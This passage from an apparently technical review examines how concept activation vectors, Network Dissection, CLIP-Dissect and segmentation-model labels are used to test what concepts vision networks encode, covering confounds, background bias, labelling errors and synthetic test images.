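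Adding pumpkins and traffic cones to the control folder, or blue basketballs to the concept folder, helps break the link between orange and basketballs. A mask around each ball wouldn't break it, because the orange is inside the mask. Masks do help with things next to the ball, like the court or the players' jerseys.

Kim and colleagues offer two easy safeguards. One is to sort new images by how closely their activations align with the CAV, and look at both ends of the list. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the CEO photographs showed people in pinstriped clothes. If pumpkins ranked highest for "basketball", the CAV would probably have captured round orange objects in general. The other is a relative CAV, which uses related concepts as the control. If the control images for "striped" show dotted and meshed textures,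 the CAV can't simply represent "close-up of a texture".

### Backgrounds

Training on masks doesn't fully stop a concept detector from relying on the concept's surroundings. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that locate a concept by applying one linear classifier at every position of the activation map. They trained these detectors on masks, using Fong and Vedaldi's method and a variant that fits one vector per image and averages the vectors. The study covered 20 concepts from one dataset and 50 from another, in seven networks, including ordinary classifiers, object detectors and transformers (a newer design than convolutional networks).

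The detectors were tested on objects cut out and pasted onto photographs of ten kinds of scene. Their IoU on each kind was then compared with their IoU on a random mix of scenes. Pasting leaves visible edges in both cases, so the edges shouldn't affect the comparison much.

The background clearly affected the IoU. With the first method, the IoU for boats was 21 percent above average on open land and 38 percent below average in engine rooms. For cats, it was 8 percent above average indoors. These percentages are relative to an average IoU of roughly 0.45 in late layers.

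Not all of these differences reflect learned associations. Engine rooms lowered the score for almost every concept, which suggests that cluttered scenes are difficult in general. Potted plants scored 17 percent lower in gardens, presumably because they are hard to distinguish from the plants around them. The result for cats is better evidence of a learned association, since cats are usually photographed indoors. Schwalbe and colleagues worry most that a driving system could miss animals on roads, but road scenes changed the IoU for elephants, foxes, bears and wild boar by less than 3 percent with either method. Street signs lost almost 10 percent on roads with the first method, which is more surprising because that is where they are normally found.

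Schwalbe and colleagues then trained new detectors on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. These did better on new backgrounds and as well or nearly as well on the original photographs. One new background per training image was enough. Detectors for cows, dogs, dining tables and people were among those that improved most, so their original training images were probably part of the problem. If a detector trained this way still does badly on some background, the cause may lie in the network itself. However, cutting out the objects requires masks, which a tester with two folders of images doesn't have. A vector fitted to whole images also has less protection against learning the background, because its training labels don't mark which part of the photograph matters.

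### Another dataset, another answer

If the vector depends on what else is in the photographs, two datasets should give different vectors for the same concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a ResNet-18 that recognises places. It used two parts of Broden, ADE20K and Pascal, as separate datasets and fitted a CAV on each for 32 concepts, such as "rock" and "bag". The vectors predicted the concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. But the cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged only 0.078. In the layer's 512 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so the two vectors for a concept were on average only slightly more similar than random ones.

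These datasets differ a lot, even in photographs of the same thing. Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20K images. Bedroom photographs in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20K show the whole room. The method may also explain part of the disagreement, because these CAVs were classifier weights, and a classifier also adjusts its weights to cancel whatever varies in its dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with mean differences, which would have helped separate the two causes.

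Masks did not prevent the problem either. With Network Dissection, 60 of the 123 units that passed the threshold on both ADE20K and Pascal got very different names from the two datasets. One unit was labeled "tent" with ADE20K and "bus" with Pascal, where its IoU for "bus" was 0.28. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), which counts 69 mismatched units instead of 60, reports that only 7 of them passed the threshold for both concepts, which suggests that most do not respond to both.

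Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. That seems right for explaining what the network does in ordinary use. Such a dataset is less helpful for separating a concept from the things that usually appear with it, because it contains the same correlations as the training data.

### What can go wrong inside a single test

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of generated images, to study such problems while controlling the coincidences. Each image contains four simple objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. Classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", and an image can belong to several classes.

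In one version of the Elements dataset, every combination of properties was equally likely. For a network trained on this version, only the concepts "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", as expected. In a second version, only triangles could be red, and "red" also had a high score because its CAV had moved closer to the CAV for "triangle". Nicolson and colleagues call such CAVs entangled. They consider the high score for "red" misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it evidently did not need red.

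The score may have been right, however. In this version a red striped object is always a striped triangle, so a network that took red as extra evidence would never make a mistake. Testing the network on a red striped square would show whether it does this, but the dataset has none. The orange basketball example had the same problem, except that here the coincidence is in the network's own training data. A better concept folder may not fix it, because the network may never have learned to treat the two properties separately.

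The choice of layer matters as well. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, a linear classifier could recognise "striped" with more than 96 percent accuracy in every layer they tested. Yet only the latest of these layers gave TCAV scores suggesting that stripes matter for tigers and leopards. To measure how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues computed

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a score above the random baseline − 0.5)|

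This score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0.5 if three layers agree and one disagrees, and 0 if the layers split evenly. The average was 0.87 for the ResNet-50 and 0.84 for Elements, so layers mostly agree. But 14 percent of the combinations of concept and class in the ResNet-50, and 23 percent in Elements, scored 0.5 or less. Someone who tests only one layer can't tell whether the combination they are testing is one of these.

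CAVs can also depend on position. In a convolutional layer, the classifier usually has a separate weight for each channel at each place in the activation map. If the stripes in the concept folder are always on the left, the CAV will represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues detect this by mapping the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each place. They also used position-specific CAVs to test a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones.

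Nicolson and colleagues also tested a network that diagnoses melanoma. They fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels, with 70 images per concept. With random images as the control, the classifiers were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, where guessing gives 50. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent, but the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels were now more similar to each other than to those for any other concept, probably because they shared a control folder. The team concluded that neither set of CAVs was fit for use. A tester who looked only at the TCAV scores would probably have believed them, because many were consistent across layers and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

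### Readable, dedicated or used?

Two sets of images, one with a concept and one without, are enough to show that the concept can be read from a layer, provided a classifier trained on the layer's activations does well on new images. Some of the new images have to show the concept without the things that usually appear with it, and others have to show those things without the concept. If accuracy is as low as it was for the melanoma features, there is no point in computing a TCAV score.

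INVERT provides weaker support for the claim that a unit is dedicated to a concept. A high AUC means that the unit is usually more active when the concept is present, but the unit may respond just as strongly to things that are rare or absent in the control images, as the "African chameleon" unit did.

TCAV is meant to test the third claim, that the output depends on the concept. It measures how the class score changes when the network's activations move slightly in a given direction, but its significance test doesn't establish that the direction represents stripes. The altered activations also may not match those produced by any possible photograph. Showing that a zebra classifier depends on stripes requires changing the stripes in the images and measuring how the output changes.

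## Masks and labels supplied by other models

Even for a test with example images, a person has to find and sort the photographs, and sorting them doesn't record where the concept appears in each one. A second network can find and sort the photographs and locate the concept. Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model to draw masks in 2020, but it could recognize only a fixed list of concepts. Newer models accept almost any short description. Some outline the thing described, while others only score how well the description fits the whole photograph.

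### Masks for any concept on a list

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin keep the search for logical formulas that Mu and Andreas introduced, but get the masks from an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which draws masks for concepts named in words. They mainly use CAT-Seg, which assigns each pixel the best-fitting concept from a list.

The user writes the list of concepts, and CAT-Seg gives each pixel only one label from it, so a pixel labeled "cat" couldn't also be labeled "animal". To avoid this, the user puts the two concepts in separate lists, and CAT-Seg labels the photographs once for each list. Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5 percent of a unit's activations, but La Rosa and Gilpin divide all of them into five ranges with a standard clustering algorithm. For each range, a beam search looks for the formula of up to three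 concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, whose mask has the highest IoU with the regions where the activation falls in that range.

La Rosa and Gilpin tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, using photographs from ADE20K, which also has human masks. In the highest range, the average IoU was 0.079 with CAT-Seg's masks and 0.070 with human masks. In the lowest range, it was 0.212 with CAT-Seg's masks and 0.219 with human masks. They conclude that using model masks does no significant harm.

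The IoU figures are weak support for this, because the search scores each formula against the same masks it used to find the formula. Masks from a segmentation model that confuses the same things as the tested network could get a higher IoU than perfectly accurate masks. The result also depends on the dataset. On one of six other datasets, with a sample of 50 units, human masks gave an IoU of 0.077 in the highest range and CAT-Seg's masks gave 0.051.

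A more informative test is whether both kinds of mask lead to the same words. From the lowest activation range to the highest, the formulas shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 percent of their concepts. Agreement is therefore worst for the strongest activations, which are the ones people usually want to explain. In the lowest ranges, the search often returns the same default formula whatever the unit does. Some disagreements are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same unit. Others come from errors, such as CAT-Seg often labeling vertical tanks as arcade machines. For 19 percent of the concepts, the mismatched words seldom or never applied to the same photographs, so they are probably not two names for one thing.

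La Rosa and Gilpin designed the method for datasets without human masks. Their example is a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species. They compared CAT-Seg's masks with those of a fixed-vocabulary segmentation model and with human masks from ADE20K. Using the ADE20K masks meant showing the bird network photographs of rooms and streets. One hundred people then rated the formulas from 1 to 5 on whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision) and were useful for the task (relevance).

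| Source of the masks | Photographs | IoU in the highest range | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (ADE20K) | Rooms and streets | 0.052 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Model with a fixed vocabulary | Birds | 0.029 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| CAT-Seg | Birds | 0.077 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

With the borrowed masks, the best matches in the highest range included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22. The units may respond to pool tables, but this doesn't help explain how the network identifies birds. Borrowing another dataset for its masks is a bad idea.

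The large gap in relevance comes mostly from the choice of photographs and from a list that included bird species and the colours of their parts, so it doesn't show that CAT-Seg's masks are accurate. Alignment is closer to a measure of accuracy, and on alignment CAT-Seg was only slightly ahead of the borrowed masks and behind the model with a fixed vocabulary, whose formulas often contained safe, general words like "bird" or "animal".

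An incomplete list also causes errors, because CAT-Seg has to label every pixel and gives a wrong label to anything the list doesn't cover. La Rosa and Gilpin added "background" and "other" to the bird lists to reduce this. These segmentation models are also weak on patterns. Most of them learned from phrases like "a photo of a ...", which suit objects but sound odd with "striped". A tester can use an open vocabulary to ask for the masks of stripes that Broden lacks, but those masks may not be good.

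A missing concept is easy to add. One unit in the place-recognising network seemed to respond to shop windows, but ADE20K has no such label, and the best match was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and generated new masks, the unit's formula included them and the IoU rose. Bad suggestions do little harm, because the search drops concepts that don't fit. But trying more concepts tends to raise the best score by chance, so the tester should check that the improvement holds on new photographs.

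### Concept tests with SAM models

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a segmentation model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every object that matches it. Its training data included 4 million different phrases. Unlike CAT-Seg, it handles one phrase at a time. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026) points out that its masks for related concepts, such as "person" and "rider", can therefore overlap in any way. Overlap is a problem when each pixel needs a single label, but it suits concept tests, where a pixel can have several labels, as in Broden. SAM 3 can also return an empty mask when nothing matches the phrase, so it doesn't need a complete list of concepts.

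Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, uses SAM 3 to look for concepts in SDXL, a text-to-image model. The units in this case are the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. For the concept "horse", the test runs as follows:

1. A fast version of SDXL generates pictures from prompts such as "a horse in the jungle", while the program records the activations at each position.
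2. SAM 3 outlines the horses. The program shrinks each mask to the size of the activation map and counts a position as "horse" if more than half of its pixels are inside the mask.
3. The program ranks the features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on horses than on the masked objects in pictures of other concepts.
4. It looks for the smallest number of top-ranked features, up to 64, with which a linear classifier can separate horse positions from the rest. The classifier has to reach 95 percent of the accuracy that it reaches with all features.

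The last step compares positions inside and outside the mask in the same pictures, so both groups share a prompt, a style and a background. Even if every horse stood in a jungle, a feature for "jungle" would not help tell the two groups apart. This is an advantage over comparing two folders of whole images.

The 95 percent rule is lenient for small objects. Suppose horses cover 10 percent of the positions and the classifier with all features is 94 percent accurate. The target is then 0.95 × 94, or about 89 percent, so a classifier that always answers "no horse" would pass with 90 percent. As a final test, Baker checks whether suppressing the chosen features removes horses from the generated pictures, and whether adding those features makes horses appear in pictures of other things.

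Masks can also reduce how much the background of the example images contributes to a CAV. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) start from a list of attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a dog breed. They run GroundedSAM, another model that draws masks from text, on photographs of the class and keep the attributes that GroundedSAM finds often enough. The CAV is the difference of means between segments that show the attribute and segments that show other attributes.

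If a tester keeps only the ear in a picture and fills the rest with grey, the ear's outline becomes a strong edge, and the network responds to that edge as well as to the ear. To avoid this, Elisha and colleagues pass the mask through a convolutional network along with the image, and at each layer they discard activations from outside the segment.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, use a similar masking technique but no list of words. The original SAM, an earlier model in the same series, outlines the regions of a photograph without naming them. The method then groups the regions by how the tested network represents them, and people look at each group to see what its regions have in common, so no labelling model can attach a wrong name. However, because the method finds the groupings the network makes, it can't directly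 test whether the network encodes a concept the tester chose in advance.

### CLIP-Dissect

If location doesn't matter, a vision-language model can supply the labels for whole photographs. The best known is CLIP, which converts a photograph or a phrase into a vector. Its training on pairs of images and texts made the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use it to name units in three steps:

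1. CLIP computes a vector for every photograph in the probing dataset and for every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. The inner products of these vectors form a table with one row per photograph and one column per word. The column for "striped" is a concept label vector with graded scores instead of yes or no.
2. The tested network processes the same photographs, and the program records the unit's average activation for each.
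3. The program compares the unit's activations with every column and names the unit after the word with the best match.

The choice of comparison matters a lot. With ordinary cosine similarity, only 16 percent of the output neurons of a ResNet-50 got the right name, compared with 95 percent for the measure that Oikarinen and Weng prefer. For a word t, that measure is

score(t) = Σᵢ log[1 + mᵢ (p(t|xᵢ) − 1)] − log p(t)

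Here p(t|xᵢ) is the probability that CLIP assigns to word t, among the words on the list, for photograph xᵢ. The weight mᵢ falls from 0.998 for the photograph with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. If p(t|xᵢ) is 1, the photograph's term is 0. If p(t|xᵢ) is 0, the term is log 0.002, or −6.2, for the first photograph and log 0.03, or −3.5, for the hundredth. This limit prevents a single stray photograph from ruling out a word. The last part of the formula subtracts an average over all units in the layer, which lowers the score of vague words that would fit any unit.

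The 95 percent is for an easy case, since the list contained the 1,000 correct class names and the photographs were of the kind the network had learned from. With photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, accuracy fell to 46 percent. The comparison with Network Dissection was fairer on a network trained on places, where both methods used Broden's photographs and concepts. CLIP-Dissect named 58 percent of the output neurons correctly and Network Dissection 44 percent, although only Network Dissection had the human labels. Hidden units have no known correct names, so Oikarinen and Weng looked at 500 random units and judged the description a good match for about 65 percent of them. CLIP-Dissect described five layers of the ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

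Using pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This can only work if CLIP and the tested network both represent the same pictures as slightly heron-like. The result is impressive, but it also means that the method can name a unit after something that appears in none of the pictures, so users should test the name on pictures of the real thing.

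Low-level concepts are harder to identify without location information. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) object in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* that CLIP-Dissect can return "zebra" for a unit that responds to stripes.

### Vectors from words and answers to questions

CLIP can replace the two folders for a CAV as well. LG-CAV (2024), short for "language-guided CAV", starts with unsorted photographs and CLIP's score for "striped" on each of them. It then fits a direction in the tested network's layer so that the values along it follow those scores. Text2Concept (2023) fits a linear map W from the tested network's activations h to CLIP's space, which needs photographs but no labels. If t is CLIP's vector for "striped", then

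(W h) · t = h · (Wᵀt)

so Wᵀt is a direction in the tested network's own activation space and can serve as a CAV. Both methods make it cheap to try thousands of concepts, but the vectors inherit CLIP's associations. If CLIP gives a high "striped" score to any photograph of a savannah, the direction will partly represent savannahs.

A tester can also ask a vision-language model whether a photograph shows stripes, and use the answer as the label. Such questions were used to filter SUB, a set of generated bird images. Carion and colleagues provide some evidence that asking a second model reduces errors. They trained Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to answer multiple-choice questions about SAM 3's masks, including whether the masks cover every instance of the concept. They then measured agreement with human labels on whether the concept is present, using the Matthews correlation,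 which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. SAM 3 alone scored 0.82. Using Llama's answers to decide on presence raised this to 0.86, still below the human annotators' 0.94.

### Photographs from a web search

A search engine is the crudest of these labelling tools because the tester assumes that every image it returns for "crosswalk" shows a crosswalk. Dalal and colleagues used Google Images to check names for the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of place.

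The names came from concept induction. For each neuron, the program collects two groups of photographs, those that activate it to at least 80 percent of its maximum and those that activate it to at most 20 percent. ADE20K lists the objects in every photograph. The program matches these objects to a hierarchy of about 2 million categories from Wikipedia and searches for the category that best separates the two groups. For neuron 1, the result was "crosswalk".

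To check this name, Dalal and colleagues downloaded 233 images of crosswalks and ran 186 of them through the network. Neuron 1 activated for 165 of these (89 percent). They count a name as confirmed if at least 80 percent of the images activate the neuron, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They used the other 47 images for a Mann–Whitney test, the rank test that INVERT also uses. The average activation was 4.17 for crosswalks and 0.67 for images of other concepts, a difference far too large to be chance.

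In total, they confirmed names for 20 neurons, and 19 of these passed the rank test. They also tried names from CLIP-Dissect and the language model GPT-4, which passed both checks for 8 and 25 neurons respectively. They still prefer concept induction because it produced 19 different names, compared with 5 from CLIP-Dissect and 12 from GPT-4. It isn't obvious that variety should count for more than the number of neurons named.

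A more serious weakness of the 80 percent rule is that it ignores how the neuron responds to everything else. Neuron 0 responded to 89 percent of images of buildings, but also to 72 percent of images of other things. It was the only neuron whose confirmed name failed the rank test. A follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), therefore measures how often each neuron responds to images that don't show its concept. The neuron for "central reservation", the strip that divides a road, responded to 85 percent of such images, but its activation reached 40 percent of its maximum for only 20 percent of them, and 60 percent of its maximum for only 3 percent.

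Groups of neurons were more selective than single neurons. Three neurons labeled "skyscraper" each responded to more than half of the images without skyscrapers, but all three responded together to only 29 percent of them. All three responded to 95 percent of the images with skyscrapers. This fits the earlier evidence that networks often spread a concept over several units.

To test whether these error margins hold for ordinary photographs, the researchers chose 1,050 from ADE20K and paid people to add missing labels. Most of the margins held, but two of the exceptions were large. At 20 percent of the maximum activation, the false alarm rate for "buffet" was 12 percent on web images and 26 percent on ADE20K, and for "crosswalk" the rates were 7 and 16 percent. One search result for "crosswalk" showed mostly sky and a sign, and several others were computer-generated, so web images may differ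 from photographs in content and style.

The follow-up also misinterprets its 12 percent margin for "buffet" as the chance that a detection is wrong. The margin is the share of photographs without a buffet that activate the neuron. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and all 10 activate the neuron, about 123 of the other 990 will also activate it, so more than 90 percent of the detections will be wrong. The margins are useful for comparing neurons, but a user can't apply them to a single photograph without knowing how common the concept is.

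### Errors in the labels

The labelling model's errors also matter more when a concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show stripes, and the model labels 91 of them correctly but also gives the label to 3 percent of the 9,900 without stripes. It then labels 388 photographs as striped, and 297 of these labels are wrong. A unit that detects stripes perfectly would have an AUC of only about 0.62 against these labels, and a tester would probably dismiss it.

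Real error rates depend on the task. On photographs that contain the concept, SAM 3 scored 66 out of 100 for finding and outlining the objects, compared with 77 for people, according to Carion and colleagues. On a version of ADE20K with 847 categories, its average IoU against the human masks was only 13.8 percent, compared with 65.2 percent on street scenes. Some of the low ADE20K score must come from the category names, since even human annotators often disagree about what to call things in that dataset. But Broden takes many of its concepts from the same source, so SAM 3's masks may be a poor replacement for Broden's human masks.

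The labelling model's training also matters. A segmentation model is poor at detecting whether a concept is present unless it has been trained with "hard negatives", which are phrases for things that a photograph might plausibly contain but doesn't. In smaller experiments by Carion and colleagues, the Matthews correlation for presence rose from 0.44 without hard negatives to 0.68 with 30 per image.

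SAM 3 also misses some kinds of concept. It computes a score for whether the concept is present and, separately, a map of where it is. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that for edges and camouflaged objects, the map is often correct, but a low presence score suppresses the result. This is a problem for testing a network's early layers, where edges are an obvious concept to test for.

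Labelling errors unrelated to the tested network mostly lower the scores of good units. Errors that both networks make are worse, because they can make a unit appear to detect a concept that it doesn't. Ghorbani and colleagues found that classifiers may recognise basketball by the players' jerseys. If the labelling model does the same, it will report a basketball wherever there is a jersey, and a unit for jerseys will look like an excellent detector of basketballs. More photographs of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. The heron neuron that CLIP-Dissect named from dolphins shows that two networks can share associations that have little to do with what is in the picture, although in that case the shared association happened to lead to the right name.

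The test results also depend partly on which model supplies the labels. La Rosa and Gilpin repeated their test with five open-vocabulary models. One of them, OpenSeeD, had the same training data and pre-trained core as the fixed-vocabulary model. In the highest range for the place-recognising network, these two had almost the same average IoU, 0.064 and 0.065, while the other four were between 0.075 and 0.082. La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that the shared core explains this. It would therefore make sense to use two labelling models with different training data and check by hand the photographs on which they disagree. This would still miss mistakes that both models share with the tested network, so a person should also label a random sample.

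### Medical and industrial images

All of these methods work best on everyday photographs. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may fail on networks for specialised tasks, such as classifying astronomical images, because CLIP has not learned the relevant concepts. Carion and colleagues found that SAM 3 scored 15.2 out of 100 on a collection of specialised detection datasets when given only the objects' names, and 36.5 after training on ten examples. They describe the collection's specialised names as outside the model's current scope.

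A model prompted with text can miss even a simple body part. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts* (2026) compared SAM 3 with its predecessor SAM 2, which needs someone to point at the object first. On three of four datasets, SAM 3 with a text prompt drew the least accurate pupil masks by a small margin. But it failed to find the pupil more than eight times as often as SAM 2 did. A concept test that used these masks as labels would count each of these failures as a photograph without a pupil.

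So the hospital that wants to test its X-ray network can't simply replace the radiologist with a general labelling model. When Carion and colleagues moved to new kinds of images, their automatic checker could still assess the quality of a mask, but it needed some new human labels before it could detect missing masks. The radiologist's time is therefore probably best spent on the X-rays in which the model found nothing.

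## Images built from known parts

A program that draws a picture can also label it exactly with almost no extra work, because it already computes where everything goes. To draw a triangle, it works out which pixels lie inside the outline and colours them. It can then mark the same pixels in a second, blank image to make a pixel mask. If a square later covers part of the triangle, the program removes the covered pixels from the mask. A renderer, which computes how a three-dimensional scene looks to a camera, can also produce masks because it has to work out which surface is visible at each pixel. The labels therefore don't depend on a labelling model, whose mistakes the tested network might share.

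The program also controls which properties occur together. It can make every combination equally common, as Nicolson and colleagues did in one version of Elements, or draw the same scene twice with a single change. The tester also chooses the rule that assigns pictures to classes, and can make the class depend on one concept alone. A network that then classifies new pictures correctly must use that concept, unless the program has accidentally introduced another clue to the class.

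### Drawn shapes

Lovering and Pavlick built their images from eight basic concepts: three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and two kinds of edge (clean or fuzzy). Combining one of each gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes. Each class has a made-up name and 1,000 training images. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

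The researchers tested five networks. Three were pretrained, one on labelled photographs and two as part of CLIP, and the researchers did not change their weights. They trained the other two on the shapes. For each network, they fitted one linear classifier to predict the class, and linear probes to detect the layout, the shape and the edge.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Draw the same scene in all 18 versions and check whether the named class changes as it should | About 98 percent correct |
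| Reuse | Fit a probe for a property on some classes and test it on others | About 75 percent correct after fitting on classes that differ only in that property, and better after fitting on most classes |
| Modularity | Delete a property from the activations and run all the probes | The deleted property mostly falls to about chance, while the others mostly stay readable |
| Causality | Delete a property and check the named class | All five networks still distinguish classes that differ only in the deleted property |

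For the grounding test, the program drew each of 1,000 random sets of positions and sizes in every version, so only the difference between versions could explain a change in the answer. The researchers also made the test harder by giving each class its own colour in 99 percent of the training pictures. On new pictures where colour was no longer a clue, the trained networks still named the right class about 75 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing.

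The deletion procedure may have caused the failure on causality, but deleting more directions didn't help, since it damaged all the properties at once. Alternatively, Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "dax" as a whole, separately from "oval" and "horizontal", and that the classifier may use only the whole. They looked for signs that earlier layers build the whole from its parts. As expected, the classes became readable only after the basic concepts did. But in most networks, the class classifier and the concept probes made different mistakes on individual pictures until the last layer, so the question remains open.

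The labels describe exactly what the program drew, but people don't always see the same thing. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to classify new pictures. The majority answer was right only 63 percent of the time, often because people couldn't tell a clean edge from a fuzzy one. A network that separates these edges almost perfectly has learned a real property of the pictures, but it is doubtful that this property is a human concept.

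Drawn masks also help check methods that search a network for concepts without a list of names. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tried such a method on artificial images with a known set of concepts. In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) also asked where each concept is. Their method describes every pixel by the network's activations there and sorts these descriptions into clusters, each treated as a concept. As *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) explains, a concept's mask consists of the pixels whose descriptions are closest to the centre of its cluster. On artificial images, a tester can compare this mask with the one the program drew instead of guessing what the cluster means.

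A method can locate a concept correctly and still misjudge how much it matters to the network. *CENDRe* (2026) compared several methods on artificial time series (sequences of measurements such as sensor readings). On one group of nine datasets, a version of ECLAD was best at matching the known concepts, with an average score of 0.741. It was worst at judging their importance, scoring 0.556, while the best method scored 0.858. Detecting a concept doesn't guarantee locating it accurately either. In *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (2020), linear probes detected ten concepts in pictures of drawn shapes with average accuracies between 73 and 86 percent, depending on the network. But the maps meant to show the concepts' locations often highlighted other shapes too, and for some concepts they failed on almost every picture.

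### Rendered birds

The cartoon birds in Pahde and colleagues' TCAV experiment come from the *FunnyBirds* renderer (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023). It attaches a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail to a plain body, then adds background objects and varies the lighting and viewpoint. With 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, there are 2,592 possible birds. Hesse and colleagues picked 50 of these at random as species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with a mask for every part.

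Knowing the parts of each species doesn't reveal which parts a network uses. The tail and wings have only 54 combinations, but these two parts are often enough to identify one of 50 species, so a network could be very accurate without ever using the beak. Hesse and colleagues therefore list every set of parts that is enough to identify a species. A network that gets the species right must use at least one of these sets.

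To find out which parts matter, they remove one part at a time and measure how much the score for the species drops. A bird without a beak would normally be a strange input, so they include birds with missing parts in the training images and count every species that still fits as correct. They put "ground truth" in quotation marks when describing the resulting importance scores, because removing single parts assumes that each part contributes separately. If the tail and the wings were each enough to identify the species, removing either would not change the score, and both would look unimportant.

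### The true direction of a concept

Pahde and colleagues also used these birds to compute the true direction of a concept, against which they compared the types of CAV. In one of their classes, the defining part is a certain yellow beak. For each bird x⁺ with this beak, they rendered a second bird x⁻ with another, randomly chosen beak and everything else unchanged. If h(x) stands for the activations at one layer, the true direction for pair number i is

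dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)

To see why this isolates the beak, suppose that the activations are a sum of what the yellow beak contributes, b, and what everything else contributes, r. With the other beak, which contributes b′, the sum is r + b′. Then

dᵢ = (r + b) − (r + b′) = b − b′

The wings, the lighting and the background are all in r, so they cancel. What remains stands for "this beak instead of another one". In a real network the contributions don't simply add up, so dᵢ varies from bird to bird. Averaging over n pairs gives a single direction:

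d̄ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁻)

Suppose a layer has two activations. Swapping the beak changes them from (2, 2) to (5, 3) in one bird and from (2, 8) to (4, 7) in another. The differences are (3, 1) and (2, −1), and their average is (2.5, 0). A CAV of (1, 0) matches this average perfectly. Pahde and colleagues use a stricter score, which averages the cosine similarities between the CAV v and the individual differences:

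alignment = (1/n) Σ cos(v, dᵢ)

In the example, the cosines are 0.95 and 0.89, so the alignment is 0.92. No single CAV can have an alignment of 1 if the concept moves the activations in different directions in different images.

This was the score on which the difference of two means beat the classifier. The definition of the score partly explains the result, because d̄ is itself a difference of two means, taken over perfectly matched folders. The two kinds of vector also respond differently to the scale of the activations. If one activation becomes a thousand times larger in every image, its entry in the mean difference also becomes a thousand times larger, but its weight in an ordinary logistic classifier becomes a thousand times smaller, so the classifier's vector turns away from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

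An experiment that measured networks' accuracy gives better evidence for the mean difference. Pahde and colleagues pasted a timestamp onto 1 percent of the melanoma photographs in a skin-cancer dataset, which taught the networks to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma. They then retrained each network with a penalty for being sensitive to the CAV for "timestamp". If the CAV is accurate, the network should stop relying on timestamps. On test photographs that all had a timestamp, the accuracy of VGG-16 rose from 28 to 69 percent when the CAV came from the mean difference, but to at most 37 percent when it came from any of four kinds of linear classifier. However, in a ResNet-18 that had learned to rely on the brightness of hand X-rays, the best classifier raised accuracy from 48 to 74 percent, while the mean difference raised it to 67 percent.

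### Patches pasted onto noise

Parts cut out of photographs look more realistic than cartoon beaks, and their locations are still known because a program pastes them in. Researchers measuring how a concept affects a network's output have also pasted objects into scenes and drawn simple coloured bars. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) used pasted patches to test object detectors, which find objects in a photograph and draw a box around each. They checked whether a CAV for "head", "torso" or "legs" comes out the same each time it is fitted.

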